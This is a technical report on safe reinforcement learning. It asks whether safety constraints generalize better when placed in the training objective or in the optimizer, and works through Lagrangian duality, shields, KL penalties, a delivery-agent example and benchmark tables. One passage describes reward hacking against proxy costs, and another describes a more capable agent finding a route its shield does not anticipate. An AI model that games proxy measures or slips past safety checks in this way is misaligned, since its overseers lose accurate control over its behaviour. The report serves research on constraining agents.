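# Safety Constraints in the Optimizer or in the Objective: Which Generalize Better

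## Two places to put a safety constraint

In machine learning, a safety constraint requires a system to keep some measure of harm within a limit while it does the job it is trained for. A delivery robot should not hit pedestrians, for example, and a chatbot should not give instructions for making weapons. Developers can put the constraint in the objective, the quantity that training maximizes, so that unsafe behaviour lowers the score. Or they can leave the objective unchanged and restrict the optimizer, the procedure that searches for a high score, so that certain actions or changes to the model are unavailable. Researchers disagree about which choice produces behaviour that stays safe when conditions differ from those in training. Some hold that the choice makes no difference, because either kind of constraint can be rewritten as the other.

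Most of the precise work on this question comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models after the initial training on text. The model is then the agent and the words it writes are its actions, so the same terms apply.

### Reward, cost and budget

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Usually it is a neural network that takes in the current situation and assigns each available action a probability. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task, and training changes the network's parameters to increase the total reward. J_R(π) denotes the average total reward the agent receives under a policy π. Ordinary reinforcement learning aims only to maximize J_R(π).

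Safety enters as a second number, the cost. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), built a suite of simulated robot tasks called Safety Gym, where the cost is by default 1 on any step in which the robot does something unsafe, such as knocking into a fragile object, and 0 on every other step. Write J_C(π) for the average total cost of a policy, and d for the budget, the most cost that the developers will accept. The problem is then:

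maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A sequential decision problem of this form is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework Eitan Altman set out in 1999. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines a CMDP as an ordinary Markov decision process plus any number of cost functions, each with its own limit. The ordinary process has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each move. The policies that stay within every limit form the feasible set, and the solution is the policy in that set that earns the most reward.

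Ray and Achiam's team gave a reason for setting a separate budget for unsafe behaviour instead of subtracting points for it. There is generally a point at which a system is safe enough, and reducing the cost further does nothing useful. A budget specifies that point, which a weighted sum of reward and cost can't do.

### A delivery agent with two routes

In an invented example, an agent delivers parcels one at a time and chooses between two routes. The fast route has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, because it runs past a school gate. The slow route has a reward of 6 and a cost of 0. The cost budget is an average of 0.25 per delivery. If the agent takes the fast route with probability p, its average reward is 6 + 4p and its average cost is p. Without a safety constraint, the best policy is p = 1, which gives an average reward of 10 and an average cost of 1, four times the budget.

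### Changing what the agent maximizes

Methods in the objective family change the quantity that training maximizes. The simplest is a fixed penalty. The developers choose a weight λ before training, and the agent maximizes J_R(π) − λJ_C(π). With a weight of 5, the fast route is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and the slow route is worth 6, so the agent always takes the slow route. With a weight of 3, the fast route is worth 7, so the agent always takes it. The calculation does not include the budget of 0.25, and no fixed weight makes the policy that uses exactly that budget the only best policy.

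A penalty does not always stop an agent from behaving unsafely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that an agent facing a penalty of −100 for a collision may still collide if it expects more reward elsewhere, or if its estimate of future reward is poor. OpenAI's benchmark announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), similarly describes a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the developers set the fine in advance and trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. They could instead set an acceptable collision rate and let training raise the fine until the car meets it.

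That adjustable fine is a Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the procedure replaces λ with λ + η(J_C(π) − d), or with zero if the result is negative, where η is a small step size. For simplicity, suppose the delivery agent switches at once to whichever route is currently worth more. The multiplier starts at zero, so the agent takes the fast route. That route's cost of 1 exceeds the budget by 0.75, so λ rises by 0.75η a round until the slow route is worth more. The slow route's cost of 0 is 0.25 under budget, so λ then falls by 0.25η a round. Each round of rising takes three rounds of falling to undo, so in the long run the agent spends one round in four on the fast route. Its average cost is 0.25 and its average reward is 7, which match the solution of the CMDP.

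This simplified agent switches abruptly between the routes when it should mix them. The problem also occurs in practice. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues against fixed penalties in deep learning, concedes that the multiplier and the model can oscillate or even diverge, and recommends damping the multiplier's updates.

The Lagrangian method has features of both families. As with a hard limit, the developers state a budget, and a run succeeds only if it meets that budget. But the budget affects the agent only through a penalty, since at any moment the agent is maximizing reward minus a weighted cost. Ramirez and colleagues note that a fixed penalty is the special case in which the multiplier's step size is zero. This report therefore places the Lagrangian method in the objective family. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García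 and Fernández, 2015) sets a precedent for this by dividing the field into methods that modify the optimality criterion and methods that modify how the agent explores, and putting constrained criteria in the first group. The survey also acknowledges that the categories overlap, since an agent with a different criterion will explore differently.

Language model training uses another method from this family, the KL penalty. Training starts from a reference model and subtracts from the reward β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. Suppose the delivery agent's reference policy takes the fast route on one delivery in ten. The best new policy multiplies the reference probability of each route by e^(reward/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With β = 4, the agent takes the fast route on about 23 percent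 of deliveries, just inside the budget. With β = 2, it does so on about 45 percent. The formula does not include the cost, so a KL penalty limits harm only to the extent that the reference model was harmless and harm requires moving away from it.

### Restricting what the agent can choose or learn

Methods in the optimizer family leave the reward unchanged. The most direct is the shield, or safety filter, which sits between the agent and its environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two positions for a shield computed in advance from a formal safety rule. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or it can check the chosen action and replace it only if it breaks the rule. Either way, a shield that forbids the school gate leaves the delivery agent with the slow route, which has a reward of 6 and a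 cost of 0.

The outcome is the same as under a penalty of 5, but the fast route still has a reward of 10. The objective doesn't penalize that route, so only the shield keeps the agent off it.

Other members of the family act on learning. A trust region limits how far one update may move the policy. Achiam, Held and their coauthors define it as the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most some δ. A delivery agent that takes the fast route on a tenth of its trips might move to a fifth in one update, but not to all of them. With enough updates it could still take the fast route on every trip, because the region moves along with the policy. A trust region therefore does little for safety unless something else specifies which policies are acceptable. Achiam and colleagues add the cost budget to the same step, so that the search for the next policy covers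 only those that are both nearby and, by an estimate, within budget. Projection takes an update that has left the feasible set and moves it back to the nearest point inside.

Developers can also discard training samples. Suppose a detector flags every delivery that went past the school. Developers can use this detector in either family of methods. If they penalize the flagged deliveries, each one loses points and lowers the probability of the fast route. If they drop the flagged deliveries from the update, those deliveries neither raise nor lower that probability.

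Some methods on this side are also hard to classify. Ray and colleagues describe constrained policy optimization as a method that computes a new penalty coefficient at every update, which sounds much like a Lagrangian method. A practical way to tell the families apart is to ask what happens when an unsafe action becomes more rewarding. Under a fixed penalty, enough extra reward leads the agent to take the action. The same happens under a Lagrangian method, but only until the multiplier rises enough to offset the extra reward. A working shield blocks the action regardless of the reward.

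### Limits on the average and limits on every step

The delivery agent earned a reward of 7 with the budget and 6 with the shield. The two methods enforced different requirements, because the budget limits an average while the shield limits every delivery. The gap in reward therefore shouldn't be attributed to where the constraint sits.

Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), sort seven common kinds of constraint by this distinction. Some bound an expected value, as J_C(π) ≤ d does. Others must hold with probability one, and the strictest of these apply at every step. They observe that the stricter kind usually gives more safety and less reward. In the delivery example, it reduces reward by exactly one unit per trip, because a per-delivery limit of 0.25 rules out the fast route, which has a safety cost of 1 per use.

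An expected budget limits only the average cost. Over 100 deliveries, the agent that takes the fast route a quarter of the time will pass the school 25 times on average, but in roughly one batch in ten it will pass more than 30 times. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, calls an expected budget a soft statistical statement and stresses that a policy can satisfy it while producing short bursts of unsafe behaviour. One intermediate option is a chance constraint, which caps the probability that the total cost exceeds some amount.

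One can also convert a limit on the total into a limit on each step. Wachi and colleagues prove that a cap on total cost is equivalent to a rule that no step may cost more than the remaining budget. Under that rule, with a budget of 25 for 100 deliveries, an agent that always prefers the fast route past the school would take it 25 times in a row and then never again. Tomashevskiy instead divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left and blocks any action that costs more than that. In its basic form, this rule would hold the same agent to the slow route for 76 deliveries, while unused budget accumulates, and then allow the fast route on each of the last 24. Both rules guarantee a total within 25, but they also put all the danger in one stretch, so the protection a per-step test gives depends on its threshold.

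Many methods for cumulative budgets aim to meet the limit once training has converged, while methods for per-step limits typically try to meet it throughout training. Early in training, the Lagrangian delivery agent drove past the school on every trip, which is harmless in a simulator.

### What it means for safety to generalize

The claim that one kind of constraint "generalizes better" can mean at least four things, and a method may do well on one and badly on another.

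Generalizing can mean that the policy stays safe when the constraint is gone. A penalty normally disappears after training, because nobody subtracts points from the deployed policy. A shield can stay in place, and Alshiekh and colleagues intend theirs to correct actions after deployment as well as during training. But if someone switches the shield off, or runs the policy on a system without it, the delivery agent's behaviour depends on what it learned about a route it never drove.

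Generalizing can also mean staying safe under distribution shift, when the situations an agent meets in use differ from those it met in training. For example, the agent might move to a town where the danger is a level crossing. Ramirez and his coauthors acknowledge that satisfying a constraint on the training data does not guarantee satisfying it on new data, but add that penalties need not do any better. Ray and his coauthors conjecture that cost functions, at least, should transfer well between tasks, since a rule against striking people is relevant whatever a robot is building. But their conjecture is about the specification, and even if a correct rule still applies in a new town, the policy trained on it may not be safe there.

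A third meaning concerns wrong measurements. Developers train an agent on a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the agent can score highly on it without doing what they intended. This is called reward hacking. Costs are proxies too. If the sensor at the school gate works only in daylight, a Lagrangian method will hold the recorded cost at 0.25 while the true cost rises after dark. Critics have said that constrained methods merely move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. Ray's team replied that developers can learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn rewards. That is convenient, but a learned cost function can also be wrong.

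Finally, an agent that is safe now may not stay safe as it becomes more capable. Say the delivery agent becomes a better driver and the fast route now earns 12. After the old penalty of 5, that route is worth 7, more than the slow route's 6, so the agent goes back to driving past the school. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) gives a general version of this result: a large enough penalty exists if the values the agent places on its options are bounded, but if those values can grow without limit, no fixed penalty ensures a permitted choice. A shield that recognizes the fast route would keep blocking it at any reward, but a more capable agent might discover a third route that the shield's designers did not anticipate.

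## The view that the two are equivalent

The argument for equivalence comes from duality, a part of optimization theory that replaces a limit on some quantity with a penalty for each unit of it. If developers set the right penalty, the agent should choose what it would have chosen under the limit. If this always worked, developers could put a safety constraint wherever was convenient, and neither family of methods could generalize better than the other. The theorems behind the argument cover a large class of problems, including most CMDPs, but they don't guarantee identical behaviour.

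### Turning a budget into a price

The Lagrangian, J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), is a policy's reward minus λ times the amount by which its cost exceeds the budget d. It ranks policies exactly as a fixed penalty of weight λ does, because the two differ only by the constant λd. For a policy within budget, the subtracted term is zero or negative, so the Lagrangian is at least as high as the reward. The highest Lagrangian among all policies is therefore an upper bound on the reward of any policy within budget.

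For the delivery agent, the Lagrangian is 6 + 4p − λ(p − 0.25), and each weight λ gives its own ceiling. The ceiling is 10 at λ = 0, 7.75 at λ = 3 and 7.25 at λ = 5. It is lowest at λ = 4, where it equals 7, which is also the most the agent can earn within its budget. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest ceiling and the best reward within budget. Strong duality holds when this gap is zero, as it is here. The weight that gives the lowest ceiling is the optimal Lagrange multiplier. It is also the rate at which extra budget increases the reward the agent can earn, so raising the budget by 0.01 lets the agent earn 0.04 more.

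Strong duality is typical of convex problems. A maximization problem is convex if any blend of two allowed solutions is also allowed and scores at least as high as the same blend of their scores. Even Ramirez and colleagues prove that fixed penalties are justified for convex problems. If a convex problem has multipliers at its constrained solution, that solution also solves the penalized problem that uses those multipliers as weights. A constraint that doesn't affect the solution has a multiplier of zero.

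### Why the argument covers reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is not convex in the probabilities that make up a policy. Suppose an agent earns 1 for turning left at two junctions in a row, and reaches the second junction only by turning left at the first. Always turning left earns 1, and always turning right earns 0. Averaging the probabilities of these two policies gives one that turns left half the time at each junction. It earns 0.25 in expectation, less than the two policies' average reward of 0.5.

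Averaging how often the agent takes each action in each state avoids this problem. Half of all journeys would then go left at both junctions, and the other half would go right at the first. A single policy that turns left half the time at the first junction and always at the second produces this split and earns 0.5.

Here ρ(s, a) is how often the agent is in state s and takes action a, usually with less weight on later steps. Apart from a constant factor, the total reward is the sum of r(s, a)ρ(s, a) over all states and actions, and the total cost is the sum of c(s, a)ρ(s, a). Both are linear in ρ, and so are the remaining conditions, which are that no frequency is negative and that the agent acts in each state as often as it arrives there. A CMDP is therefore a linear program, which is a convex problem. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) starts from this formulation in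 its work on training algorithms for CMDPs.

A shield fits into the same program. Blocking an action in some state means setting its frequency to zero, and that condition has its own multiplier. In the delivery example, any penalty weight above 4 gives the same result as the shield.

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) used these frequencies to prove strong duality for problems with continuous states and actions. If one blends the frequencies of the best policies for two different budgets, some policy has exactly those blended frequencies, so it meets the blended budget and earns the blended reward. The curve of the best obtainable reward against the budget therefore never dips below a straight line joining two of its points. At any budget inside the curve's range, some line touches the curve there and never passes below it.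 The slope of that line is the multiplier. For the delivery agent, the curve rises from 6 at a budget of 0 to 10 at a budget of 1, so its slope is 4 throughout.

The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that some policy's cost is strictly below the budget (Slater's condition). In the delivery example, the slow route satisfies this condition, with a cost of 0 against a budget of 0.25. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) shows that the optimal multiplier is at most the reward lost by switching to such a policy, divided by how far that policy's cost is below the budget. For the delivery agent, this bound is (7 − 6)/0.25 = 4, which equals the actual multiplier. If no policy's cost is strictly below the budget, there may be no finite multiplier that works.

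A neural network cannot represent every policy, so in practice the gap is not exactly zero. Paternain and colleagues bound it by a quantity proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where ε measures how closely the network can imitate an arbitrary policy and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies ε by 100.

The researchers tested the theory on a simulated agent that had to cross a grid by one of two bridges. The shorter path used an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99 percent probability. The gap nearly vanished when they computed the best policy exactly for each value of the multiplier. It shrank more slowly when they took one gradient step at a time, though the agent still learned to use the safe bridge. When they used very coarse policies, which treated many squares of the grid as one, the gap was large and the agent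 could not learn a successful route. They also cautioned that the assumption that a network can imitate any policy often fails, because most networks in use output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance.

### KL limits and KL penalties

The equivalence is particularly clear in language model training. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), a study of preference training for users who disagree with one another, proves that limiting the KL divergence from the reference model and penalizing it lead to the same solutions, and describes this result as standard. For a given penalty weight, the matching limit is the KL divergence between the policy that solves the penalized problem and the reference model. By strong duality, each limit also has a matching penalty weight.

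In the delivery example, a KL penalty with β = 4 led the agent to take the fast route on about 23 percent of deliveries. The KL divergence of that policy from the reference policy is about 0.073, so a hard limit of 0.073 also gives 23 percent.

A limit of zero is an exception because it violates Slater's condition. It allows only the reference policy, while any finite β shifts some probability towards the fast route. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, found the same exception in a related problem. To keep a model expressing several perspectives on contested questions, they limited the KL divergence between its mix of perspectives and a target mix. They proved that every positive limit tight enough to affect the solution has a matching penalty weight, but a limit of zero generally has no finite one.

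### One price, many policies

Strong duality guarantees that the best reward within budget equals the lowest ceiling, but not that the two problems have the same best policies. At a weight of 4, the delivery agent's Lagrangian is 6 + 4p − 4(p − 0.25), which equals 7 for every p. Taking the fast route a quarter of the time is therefore optimal, but so is taking it on every trip, which uses four times the budget. At any other weight, the best policy takes the same route every time, as it did at weights of 3 and 5, so no fixed weight selects the 25 percent mixture.

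Moskovitz and colleagues use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the mistaken belief that maximizing the penalized objective at the optimal multiplier must solve the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that never randomizes, but the optimal policy for a CMDP may have to. When it must, a policy that never randomizes scores equally well on the penalized objective at the optimal multiplier, so maximizing that objective may not produce the randomized policy that solves the CMDP.

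The 2019 paper that proved the zero-gap theorem described the constrained and penalized problems as equivalent, in the sense that varying the weights and varying the budgets trace out the same set of trade-offs. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), by the same four researchers, argues that the two are not equivalent ways of specifying a task. In its example, an agent moves between a base and two regions that it must monitor. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base, where it cannot stay for two steps in a row.

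A penalized version gives the agent a reward of 1 for each step at the base and a chosen weight for each step in a region. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for the regions. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent goes to that region and never leaves. If both weights equal 1, every step earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal. The correct policy, which tosses a fair coin at each step, is one of them, but solving the penalized problem does not single it out.

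In the delivery example, this failure does not have to make the agent unsafe. A developer who does not know the exact multiplier can deliberately set it too high, and the agent then earns 6 instead of a possible 7.

A KL penalty removes the ties because it makes the objective curve where it was flat. With β = 2, the same reference policy as before and a cost weight of about 1.8, the delivery agent has a single best policy, which takes the fast route on a quarter of deliveries. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses the same property in language model training, where a formula gives the best policy for any fixed multipliers. The scalarization fallacy is therefore a smaller problem for a language model trained with a KL penalty than for a robot trained without one.

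### A problem that no fixed weight solves

Blending frequencies makes reinforcement learning convex, but most deep learning has no equivalent method. Averaging the parameters of two good networks does not generally produce a network with their average performance. Ramirez and colleagues give a small example of what can go wrong without convexity.

Suppose we want to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε is between 0 and 1. As x increases, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best choice is the largest x the constraint allows, arcsin ε. For ε = 0.5, x is π/6, or about 0.52, and cos x is about 0.87.

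If we drop the limit and instead minimize cos x + λ sin x, the function is concave over this range, so its minimum must be at one of the two ends, where it equals 1 (at x = 0) or λ (at x = π/2). If λ is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and breaks the limit. If λ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which meets the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos x. If λ is 1, the two ends tie, and x = arcsin ε gives a higher value than either.

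Setting the penalty weight to the Lagrange multiplier of the constrained solution, ε/√(1 − ε²), does not help. For ε = 0.5, this weight is about 0.58. The penalized function then has zero slope at π/6, but that point is its maximum and therefore the worst choice available.

In the delivery example, the right policy tied for best at a weight of 4. Here the right answer is not among the best at any weight, and there is a duality gap. Because this is a minimization problem, the dual gives a lower bound instead of an upper bound. For ε = 0.5, the highest lower bound is 0.5, but the true minimum is 0.87.

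Randomizing x would close the gap, but only if the limit applies to an average. If x is 0 half the time and π/2 half the time, sin x and cos x both average 0.5, but sin x breaks the limit on half of the draws. The zero-gap theorem for CMDPs likewise concerns expected costs and allows randomized policies.

Ramirez and his coauthors explain that, in general, a fixed weight can reach only trade-offs that lie on the convex envelope of the trade-off curve. To check whether the desired trade-off lies on the envelope, a developer would first have to solve the constrained problem to learn the curve's shape around that point. Ramirez and his coauthors also found that an adjustable multiplier with enough damping reached arcsin ε for every ε they tried. The example is therefore evidence against fixed weights, but not against every method that puts safety in the objective.

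It is harder to say how often this failure happens in large networks. Paternain's bound suggests it should be mild in reinforcement learning if the network is flexible enough. But *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* points out that constrained language model training stops being concave once the policy is a network with a limited set of parameters, as it always is in practice.

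### Training paths and unfamiliar states

Two methods with the same optimum can behave differently in training. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to move while keeping its height below a limit. Learning looked stable when averaged over several runs, but in a single run the agent swung between walking normally and lying on the ground. The standard guarantees for these methods cover the agent's average behaviour over training, but developers usually deploy the final policy.

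Calvo-Fullana and colleagues saw the same pattern in the monitoring example. Over the whole run, the agent spent exactly the required third of its time in the region they tracked, although none of the policies it used solved the problem on its own. They address this by continuing to update the multipliers after deployment, so that the agent keeps switching between policies.

The linear program also leaves behaviour undefined in states the agent never visits. A policy is recovered from the frequencies by dividing ρ(s, a) by the total frequency of state s, which for an unvisited state is zero divided by zero. Two policies can solve the CMDP and agree in every situation that arises in training, yet do opposite things in a new one. How a network behaves there depends on its architecture and training history, which are not part of the theorem.

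A policy can break the constraint even when every state is familiar, if the states occur at different frequencies than before. An ordinary Markov decision process has a policy that is best from every starting state, but Ding and colleagues point out that the best policy for a CMDP often depends on where the agent starts. Suppose half the parcels start from a northern depot, where the fast route earns 4 more than the slow one, and half from a southern depot, where it earns 2 more. Each fast trip costs 1, and the budget is still 0.25. The best policy takes the fast route on half of the northern trips and none of the southern ones. If all parcels later start from the north, the same policy has an average cost of 0.5, twice the budget.

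### What equivalence implies about generalization

If two methods produce policies that act identically in every state, and no shield remains after training, the policies generalize identically, whether the constraint was in the optimizer or in the objective. Anyone who claims that one family of methods generalizes better must therefore point to something the theorems don't cover, such as which of several tied policies training finds, or what the network does in states not visited during training.

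They also don't address what happens when the task changes, because they match a weight to a limit for one reward function at a time. Suppose the fast route's reward rises from 10 to 12 and the developers retrain the delivery agent. With the hard KL limit of 0.073, the agent still takes the fast route on about 23 percent of deliveries, but with the penalty that used to match that limit (β = 4), it now takes the fast route on about 33 percent, which exceeds the cost budget.

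Dierking and colleagues note that their matching weight also depends on the prompt, the reward, the reference model and the target mix. They considered the hard limit impractical to enforce in training, so they used a penalty with one weight for all prompts. They also measured the mix of perspectives across prompts instead of within each one. A model could satisfy that version by answering every question one-sidedly, as long as the sides balanced overall. The KL divergence from the target mix fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in one run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in another, but the equivalence proof does not cover the procedure that produced these results.

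Where the equivalence holds, both forms have the same weaknesses. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that restricting how far a policy may move, as KL control does, limits the damage a flawed proxy reward can do, but the policy still maximizes that proxy.

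## The case for putting safety in the objective

Even when a penalty and a limit have the same solution, they can train the agent differently. Supporters of putting safety in the objective argue that if unsafe actions lower the agent's score, each one it tries pushes its policy away from that action, so it can learn to avoid it. Developers don't need a model of the environment, because the agent learns which actions are unsafe by trying them. They only need a way to measure how unsafe an action is.

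### The training signal

Policy-gradient methods run the agent for a batch of episodes, then make actions that led to good outcomes more likely and actions that led to bad ones less likely. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) scores each outcome as its reward minus λ times its cost.

Suppose a single parameter θ sets the delivery agent's probability of taking the fast route, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). With a penalty weight of λ, the penalized reward is 6 + 4p − λp, and its slope with respect to θ is (4 − λ)p(1 − p). The slope is positive without a penalty and negative when λ = 5, so adding this penalty changes each update from making the fast route more likely to making it less likely.

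The factor p(1 − p) shrinks to zero as the agent stops using the fast route. An agent that never takes that route gets no signal about it, so it has to take the unsafe route to learn to avoid it. That is tolerable in a simulator or in language model training, where a harmful answer need not reach any user. The slope is also zero at λ = 4, where every policy scores the same, so training doesn't move the agent further away from the fast route.

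Tessler and his coauthors add that an adaptive weight doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. If developers doubled every reward, they would have to retune a fixed weight, but an adaptive one would adjust by itself.

### The Lagrangian algorithm

Each round of the algorithm has three steps:

1. Policy step: the agent collects episodes, and training changes its parameters to increase J_R − λJ_C, with λ held fixed.
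2. Cost estimate: the average cost over the episodes serves as an estimate of J_C.
3. Multiplier step: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

Suppose the delivery agent described earlier switches routes gradually instead of all at once, with p changing by 0.05 × (4 − λ) in each policy step. Suppose also that η is 2 and that training starts from p = 0.5 and λ = 3. In the first round p rises to 0.55, which is 0.30 over the budget of 0.25, so λ rises by 0.6 to 3.6. In the second round p rises to 0.57 and λ to 4.24. The multiplier is now above 4, so in the third round p falls to about 0.56, while λ rises to 4.86.

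The multiplier keeps rising while the agent is over budget, even after passing the right value. By the seventh round the agent is nearly back within budget, at 26 percent, but λ has reached 6.0, so the probability keeps falling and reaches zero in the tenth round. The multiplier then declines until the agent returns to the fast route and exceeds the budget again. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes this dual lag as a general weakness of Lagrangian methods, which are unsafe while the multiplier is small and too cautious once it has grown large.

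Tessler and his coauthors deal with lag by updating the multiplier on a slower timescale than the policy. The multiplier's step size shrinks relative to the policy's, so the policy has nearly settled each time the multiplier changes. They prove that the algorithm then converges under some standard stability conditions. The policy it reaches is within budget if every local minimum of the cost is, but it may not be the best policy within budget. A slow multiplier leaves the agent over budget for longer at the start of training.

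Another remedy is proportional-integral (PI) control. The ordinary multiplier is the integral part because it adds up past violations. PI control adds a term proportional to the current violation. Suppose the delivery agent's penalty weight is λ + 5(J_C − d). In the first round the weight is 4.25 instead of 3, so the agent starts moving away from the fast route immediately. The extra term shrinks as the agent approaches its budget. The probability of taking the fast route now dips only to about 19 percent before it settles at 25. Ramirez and colleagues recommend this form of damping, although they concede that it adds another setting to tune.

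Tessler's group also made the Lagrangian method easier to combine with standard reinforcement learning. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, but this works only for quantities that add up from step to step. Average torque, for example, doesn't add up this way. Their method, RCPO, trains the critic on a per-step reward of r − λc, which does, and adjusts λ using the original constraint.

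### Fixed weights and adaptive weights

People who favor putting safety in the objective disagree about whether its weight should change during training. Tessler and colleagues compared fixed weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100 with an adaptive weight on six simulated robots, whose average motor torque had to stay below 25 percent. A fixed weight of 0.1 left a swimming robot at 33 percent but reduced a running robot's reward from about 2,990 to roughly zero. The adaptive weight brought three robots under the limit and the other three to within two percentage points of it.

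That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the fixed weights jump from 0.1 to 100 with nothing in between. The multiplier also did badly on one robot, a walker that met the limit without a penalty. The walker used 24.6 percent torque and earned a reward of 3,364 with no penalty, compared with 25.2 percent and 592 with the multiplier.

In a finer test, Ramirez and his coauthors trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 percent. They tried the same 20 numbers, spanning six orders of magnitude, first as fixed weights and then as step sizes for the multiplier. Fifteen of the step sizes hit the 70 percent target, and the other five were too small for the multiplier to converge in time. None of the fixed weights hit the target. The 14 smallest fell short, at 54 percent or less, and the six largest met the requirement but overshot it, at 75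 percent or more. The classifier trained with a multiplier was 84 percent accurate, compared with 74 percent for the one trained with the fixed weight that came closest to the target.

They acknowledge that a finer search between weights of 1 and about 2 might well find one that meets the target. So the experiment is evidence about how much work tuning takes, and doesn't show that fixed weights must fail. That work can be considerable. In another of their examples, which required setting half of a network's parameters to zero, finding an acceptable weight took seven full training runs. A constrained method can meet the requirement in one run, which takes under 2 percent longer than a penalized run.

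They also argue that a stated budget makes developers more accountable. A developer who lowers a penalty weight permits more harm, but the change can pass for routine tuning, whereas raising a stated budget is visible to anyone who checks. They concede that penalties suit soft preferences and quantities with no clear threshold. For a chatbot, this might mean penalizing long-windedness but setting a limit on dangerous instructions.

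Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) defend a fixed weight in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, but apply it only to the excess over the budget. Their objective is J_R − λ max(0, J_C − d). In the delivery example with λ = 5, this has slope 4 in p up to p = 0.25 and slope −1 after that. Unlike an ordinary fixed penalty, it makes taking the fast route on exactly a quarter of deliveries the only best policy. Any weight above 4 gives the same result.

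They also prove that the excess cost is at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. For the delivery agent, with R_max = 10 and ε = 0.01, this means a weight of at least 1,000, although any weight above 4 would be enough. In their experiments, they used a moderate weight and did not calculate R_max, so the theorem does not guarantee that their trained models have a small excess cost.

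*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) squares the excess instead. The paper studies how to explore an environment as widely as possible under a constraint. Its guarantee covers the final policy, whereas earlier guarantees for this problem covered only averages over training. But with a squared penalty and a weight of 100, the delivery agent would take the fast route on 27 percent of deliveries, and no finite weight would bring that all the way down to 25 percent.

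Ramirez and his coauthors explicitly exempt penalties on violations from their criticism, which narrows the dispute. Both sides want a stated budget, but they differ on whether to search for the right penalty weight or to penalize any excess heavily. Heavy penalties cause problems of their own. Belouadah's group warns that large coefficients can magnify errors in the estimated gradients, while small ones can let violations persist. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), blame the penalty's abrupt start at the budget. They smooth it by giving the agent a small bonus for staying inside the budget, and this bonus levels off as the cost falls further.

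### Benchmarks against constrained updates

The main alternative in these comparisons is constrained policy optimization (CPO), which builds the safety limit into each policy update. According to Belouadah and colleagues, the 2019 Safety Gym results showed simpler Lagrangian methods doing about as well as more complex trust-region methods, and sometimes better.

Later results depend on the task. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor benchmark, found that methods like CPO earned less reward when robots had to move quickly under a speed limit. In navigation tasks, where robots had to avoid hazards, these methods earned similar rewards with fewer violations. In the benchmark's speed tests with several cooperating agents, the Lagrangian method had a lower cost than the multi-agent version of CPO on six of seven tasks.

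Belouadah's group tested twelve methods, including its own, CSPO, on nine tasks from the same benchmark, with a cost budget of 25. The results below show the return and then the cost for four of the methods on the four navigation tasks.

| Task | Lagrangian | Lagrangian with PID control | CPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, buttons | 0.52 / 25.8 | −1.36 / 32.7 | 0.85 / 33.3 | 0.70 / 23.4 |
| Car, goal | 27.70 / 26.8 | 6.23 / 24.6 | 26.67 / 27.4 | 27.11 / 24.0 |
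| Point robot, buttons | 9.05 / 24.1 | 1.39 / 24.0 | 7.02 / 25.0 | 10.15 / 24.4 |
| Point robot, goal | 21.78 / 22.0 | 6.36 / 25.1 | 22.58 / 26.9 | 23.79 / 23.7 |

CPO went over budget on three of these tasks and the plain Lagrangian method on two, which is roughly the opposite of the 2023 benchmark's navigation results. On two of the speed tasks, with a four-legged robot and a humanoid, CPO's costs were below 20, while the Lagrangian method's costs were close to 25 and its return was about 3 percent higher. PID control, which extends PI control with a term for how fast the violation is changing, raised the Lagrangian method's return on all five speed tasks but cut it sharply on navigation.

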